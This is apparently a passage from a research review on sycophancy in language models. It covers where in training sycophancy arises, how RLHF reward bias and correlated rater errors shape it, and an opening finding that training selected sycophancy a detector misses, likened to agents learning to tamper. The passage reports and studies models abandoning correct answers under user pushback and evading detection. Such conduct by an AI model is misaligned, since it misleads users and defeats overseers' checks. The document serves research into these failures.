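| 8 | 96% | 30% | 73% |

At strength 8, answers the detector misses make up 86% of the remaining agreement. Training has selected for sycophancy that the detector misses, much as Uesato and colleagues' agents learned to tamper gradually. Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem but did not test their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

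### Where in training sycophancy begins

The covariance theorem describes how much RLHF changes agreement, but the starting level comes from earlier training. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. Where possible, they compared the base model, which has learned only to predict text, with later versions taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after training on preferences.

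The study found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also ranked sources much as the models trained from them did. For example, a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

Models mostly began giving way in conversation later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept a correct answer, but most fully trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. When the user named an alternative, trained models switched even more often, on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched almost as readily when they had been nearly certain. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language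 models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division inside models, with different components responding to a stated opinion and to "Are you sure?".

Even the second behaviour does not come only from preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so longer answers or explicit reasoning might change the pattern.

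Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three benchmarks and three open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This fits the covariance theorem, which allows training to raise or lower sycophancy. But it shows that correcting the reward would leave much of the behaviour in place. Human preferences might also have influenced the models earlier, because other models trained on preferences wrote some of the fine-tuning examples.

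Some sycophancy arises without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Errors that raters share

More raters would solve the problem if their errors were independent and centred on zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that shared working conditions may keep the errors from meeting these conditions. For example, raters who spend long periods with distressing material might all come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is a hypothesis, since the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and nobody has shown that strain changes the comparisons used in RLHF.

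If a fraction f of the judgments come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating answer by d, the overall probability rises by f·d. With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, it rises from 50% to 53%, however many raters take part. A reward model that fits those choices gives validating answers a bonus of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In the running example, that bonus would raise agreement from 30% to 53% at strength 8.

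Correlation between raters does not make this average shift any larger, but it makes the shift harder to detect. For raters in equal groups of n, with a correlation ρ within each group, the number of raters is effectively divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. If each makes one judgment, the standard error of the preference rate rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and a shift of 3 points is too small to distinguish from noise. Checking raters against one another would not help, because those who share the bias agree with each other.

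Changing who rates the answers might reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistake in their question. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in their own conversations, fits this conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so a proper test would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters.
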